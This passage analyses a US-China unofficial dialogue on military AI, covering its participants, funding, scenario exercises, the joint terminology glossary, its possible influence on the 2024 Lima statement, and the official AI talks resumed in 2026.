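Kahl was freer than a Brookings president in that he did not have to raise money for the institution or protect all its other programs, and he had a separate career at Stanford. But he had his own record to defend, because as an official he had overseen a defense strategy focused on China. Chinese experts might have valued hearing from him for that reason, or they might have suspected him of still arguing for the strategy. According to his biography, he also advises Macro Advisory Partners, a private consulting firm, so he had outside interests, but there is no sign that this work affected the dialogue.

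Kahl's connection to Biden was the most obvious risk. He had worked for Biden during both his vice presidency and his presidency, and the contacts that helped Kahl in 2023 were less useful after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Freeman Spogli Institute notes that Kahl has worked under administrations of both parties, but his service under a Republican president was a fellowship at the Pentagon in 2005. Allen also had ties to a Democratic president, Obama, who had appointed him as an envoy, but he had helped start the talks during Trump's first term.

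Kahl's ties to the previous administration did not stop the two teams from holding the twelfth round less than four weeks after Trump's second inauguration, but those ties could have made it harder to interest the new administration in the results. Hass had also worked for a Democratic president, but he had left government years earlier, and his role depended more on his knowledge of China than on friends in office. He may therefore have been easier to keep than Kahl through a change of administration.

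## What stayed the same in the dialogue, and what changed?

The dialogue kept a core of experts, its main donor, and its practice of working through scenarios and definitions from Allen's time into Kahl's. The agenda changed much more. The teams began with limits on AI-enabled weapons, but by 2025 they were also discussing how people might lose control of advanced AI and how terrorists might misuse it. This change began before Kahl's first known meeting, and advances in the technology explain most of it. Kahl has linked the dialogue to a 2024 statement by the two presidents on nuclear weapons, but there is no direct evidence that the talks influenced it.

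### How consistent were the teams?

Kahl said at the Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025 that the dialogue had brought together "consistent teams". That fairly describes a core group on each side, but Kahl himself had probably joined less than two years earlier.

Among the Americans, Hass had been project lead since at least 2021. Chris Meserole had been involved longer, having helped set up the talks at Brookings, and he kept taking part after he left for the Frontier Model Forum. At the webinar he spoke of "I think now 11 conversations", which would be every round up to then, including the undocumented seventh. When Jacquelyn Schneider and R. David Edelman joined is less clear. Hass credited Schneider with writing scenarios "throughout this dialogue". The introduction to the Brookings Institution podcast from Geneva mentions seven years of experience in the talks, but doesn't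 distinguish Edelman's from Hass's.

Xiao Qian is the clearest case of continuity on the Chinese side. Xiao attended the first round in 2019 and represented the project in Geneva in 2026. The project lead had already changed once under Allen, from Li Bin to Zhu Qichao. Zhu helped close the Milan round in September 2023 but is not among the 17 people on the team list in the CISS interim report of April 2024. He may still have been on the team, since the list ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", and a researcher at a military university might well be one of them.

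The senior Chinese speaker also changed. Fu Ying was chair at the sixth round in April 2022, but CISS director Da Wei spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS. CISS did not call Da the chair, so Fu may have kept that title.

Other members joined later, including Dong Ting of CISS, who came in through the terminology working group in September 2023. Xiao said at the webinar that CISS could draw on more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom came to every meeting. CISS could therefore replace individuals without rebuilding the team.

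### Money and confidentiality

According to Xiao, the Minderoo Foundation supported the first round, and Kahl said in 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without the foundation's support. Nobody at the webinar mentioned the Berggruen Institute, the other early funder. It may have stopped funding the dialogue, or the speakers may not have thanked it.

The teams relaxed their early confidentiality rule in stages. Meserole remembered "a few years" without publications, but the essays by Allen and Fu appeared only 14 months after the first round. Much more followed from 2024 on, including the interim report, a glossary and the webinar. By June 2026, Xiao and colleagues counted three research reports on terminology alone.

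The members also began to disagree in public. In 2020 Allen and Fu had published separate essays side by side. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson later proposed a way to decide which military AI risks to tackle first, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS responded under their own names. Sun argued that technical rankings would achieve little without political trust. Xiao blamed American technology restrictions for part of the distrust. The discussions at the rounds are still private, and CISS's notices summarize the subjects without attributing views to anyone.

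Government policy fits the timing of this openness better than the change of leader does, because the teams had already agreed to publish results by Allen's last round. The interim report came out weeks before the first official AI talks in 2024, and the report by Xiao and colleagues came out a month after the two presidents agreed to resume the talks. With official talks coming up, the experts had readers in government who might use their work.

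### Memos and scenarios

Meserole said the teams exchanged memos on how AI fails "especially early on", so the exchanges may not have continued, but the subject still came up. In Dubai the teams ran an exercise on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and Kahl, in his response to Sisson, proposed that the two countries build a shared classification of failures and incidents.

The scenarios began under Allen and became more elaborate. Xiao and Zhu explain that the teams invented cases because there were few real ones to study. The cases involved lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space or the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders on the battlefield.

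Schneider said at the webinar that the first exercises were simple hypotheticals meant to get people away from their prepared positions. One of the earliest included AI and nuclear use, and the participants were able to discuss it. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, because neither side would want such an accident. This let people analyze the danger without first defending their own government.

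The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider thought the choices themselves were informative because each team picked the dangers that worried it most. Later, at in-person meetings, the organizers put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, came away thinking that AI could give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation.

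However, a scenario with no named countries leaves out part of the problem, because in a real crisis over Taiwan each government would know whom it was facing and would probably suspect the worst. Participants in the exercises can find points where an accident might escalate, but they can't predict whether leaders under pressure would believe it was an accident.

### How the teams made a glossary

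The glossary began under Allen as a comparison of terms and appeared under Kahl. At the sixth round, in April 2022, the experts were still working out how to define lethal autonomous weapons. Without shared definitions, both sides could endorse "human control" and mean different things by it. The experts later agreed to form the terminology working group, which was to draw its terms from official and authoritative documents in each country.

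The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 overlaps between the two lists. If each overlap is a single term on both lists, the two sides proposed 81 different terms and shared fewer than a third of them. These figures probably date from February 2024, despite the earlier date printed in the CISS interim report.

It is less clear how far the teams had agreed on the 25. In September 2023, according to CISS, the experts still had to discuss how to interpret them. The interim report of April 2024 says that all 25 had a joint interpretation. Yet it also says that in Munich that February the teams discussed "the first six terms", which were:

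- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

Perhaps the working group had drafted all 25 and the full teams had only started to review them. Otherwise the claim looks generous.

Xiao and Zhu write that the two sides still could not fully agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The distinction matters for arms control because a simple gun can fire automatically without any AI, and a treaty would have to state whether it covers such a gun.

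Both institutions published the glossary in August 2024. Dong said the group had wanted more than agreed wording. For "meaningful human control", for example, the experts examined how each country's technical traditions and ideas about security shaped its understanding of the term, so readers can learn from the entry even where the two sides disagree.

Xiao said the nuclear powers' joint glossary had taken ten years. The AI glossary took about one year from the working group's first meeting. But governments produced the nuclear glossary, and no government has to use the AI one.

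### From weapons to loss of control

| Period | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Targets, proportionality and human oversight, training data, international norms |
| 2021–22 | Definitions, autonomous weapons, escalation, testing before deployment |
| 2023–24 | The glossary, international AI governance, military scenarios |
| 2025–26 | Loss of control, risk tiers, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological risks |

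According to CISS, the teams discussed in Munich in February 2026 what "loss of control" means and how to prevent it through alignment. Loss of control refers to AI systems acting in ways that people cannot stop or correct, and alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Risk tiers sort dangers by importance, so that governments can deal with the worst first. This is difficult because there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-driven military crisis is. Sisson therefore offered two alternatives to the usual method of multiplying probability by seriousness. Governments could count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system causes a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sun preferred the second approach, while also watching for immature systems that might suddenly become usable.

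The public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT is the best explanation for the new agenda. The Chinese experts had noted that AI governance was an important international subject, and the working group had put it on the agenda, before Kahl's first known appearance in Milan. He might have been consulted beforehand, but that is a more complicated explanation. Dong recalled that by the time she joined, AI had become a "buzz word" in international security.

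Government policy explains less of the change. In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu expected officials to find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and concluded that unofficial military talks were still necessary. If the teams had only been covering topics that governments left out, they would have had good reason to concentrate on weapons.

Kahl's influence is easier to see in the military proposals. In his response to Sisson, he argued that limits on military AI are hard to verify for two reasons. The same software can sit in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI may look just like one that doesn't. Inspections close enough to tell the difference could expose secrets. He therefore suggested steps that would be useful even without full verification, such as:

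- exchanging principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not the code
- notifying each other of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems
- requiring a human to authorize any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime
- promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications

The teams thus added new subjects without dropping weapons altogether.

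The two sides started with different views of advanced AI. When Hass raised Chinese doubts about artificial general intelligence at the webinar, Lu answered that current methods would not lead to it, and Dong said Chinese start-ups were under more pressure to make money quickly. Xiao added that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves. By September 2026, the heads of two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, were discussing artificial general intelligence in public, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

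The technology also helps explain why Michael Sellitto of Anthropic attended the Milan round. Anthropic develops some of the most advanced AI models, and experts can hardly discuss how to control such systems without the people who build them. Company staff had taken part in the dialogue before, since the Chinese team included engineers from a state-owned defense firm in 2020. Kahl may have helped bring Sellitto in, though nobody has explained the invitation. Companies like Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the rules that governments adopt.

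### Did the dialogue influence the Lima statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Kahl told the webinar that the teams had agreed on the same aim and that he was "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. He did not claim that the dialogue had caused the statement, but Andrew Forrest, the donor, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

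The two institutions could reach officials through the observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu describe. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a report proposing the principle before the governments began to negotiate it, or an official's recollection of using the teams' work. No such evidence appears to be public. Kahl also did not say when the teams reached their agreement, so it is unclear how long it preceded the presidents' statement. The glossary came out three months before the statement, but this is weak evidence of influence.

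There is also a good alternative explanation on the American side. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, released together with the defense strategy that Kahl had overseen, had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Kahl may therefore have brought an American policy to the dialogue, rather than the dialogue giving Washington a new idea. The dialogue more plausibly contributed in Beijing, if the talks helped Chinese officials see the principle as safe to accept. The Chinese members do not claim this in their later writing. Sun calls the statement a foundation for further work, and in Dubai the teams built on what the presidents had agreed.

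This uncertainty is relevant to a common objection to Track II talks, that they neither bind governments nor reach them. Edelman answered that governments can disown the experts' ideas. On the Brookings Institution podcast, he compared the talks with a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could take up or ignore. This answers the first half of the objection well, since the talks are not meant to bind anyone, but it is weaker on the second half. An official who can deny any connection with an idea has little reason to say later where it came from, so the talks may influence governments without leaving any public evidence.

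### The official talks since 2024

In California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. This led to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which disappointed Hass. No second meeting followed under Biden, and Xiao found it remarkable that more than two years had passed without another official conversation on AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place that September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

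The American and Chinese announcements used different terms for the technology. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported a White House statement that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese state news agency's announcement, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), called it artificial intelligence throughout. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel.

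At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings' China center said that official talks matter even if they start small, because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject, something a think-tank meeting cannot show, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the official dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the 19 November meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

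The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was broader than the Lima statement, but he described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering the launch of a "major military operation". The second description would leave out many uses of weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention a military agreement.

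Even if both governments confirm it, they will have to decide what counts as human involvement. Sun raised this problem in his response to Sisson, warning that the human role in many weapons systems is little more than formal approval. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced whether the November round took place.
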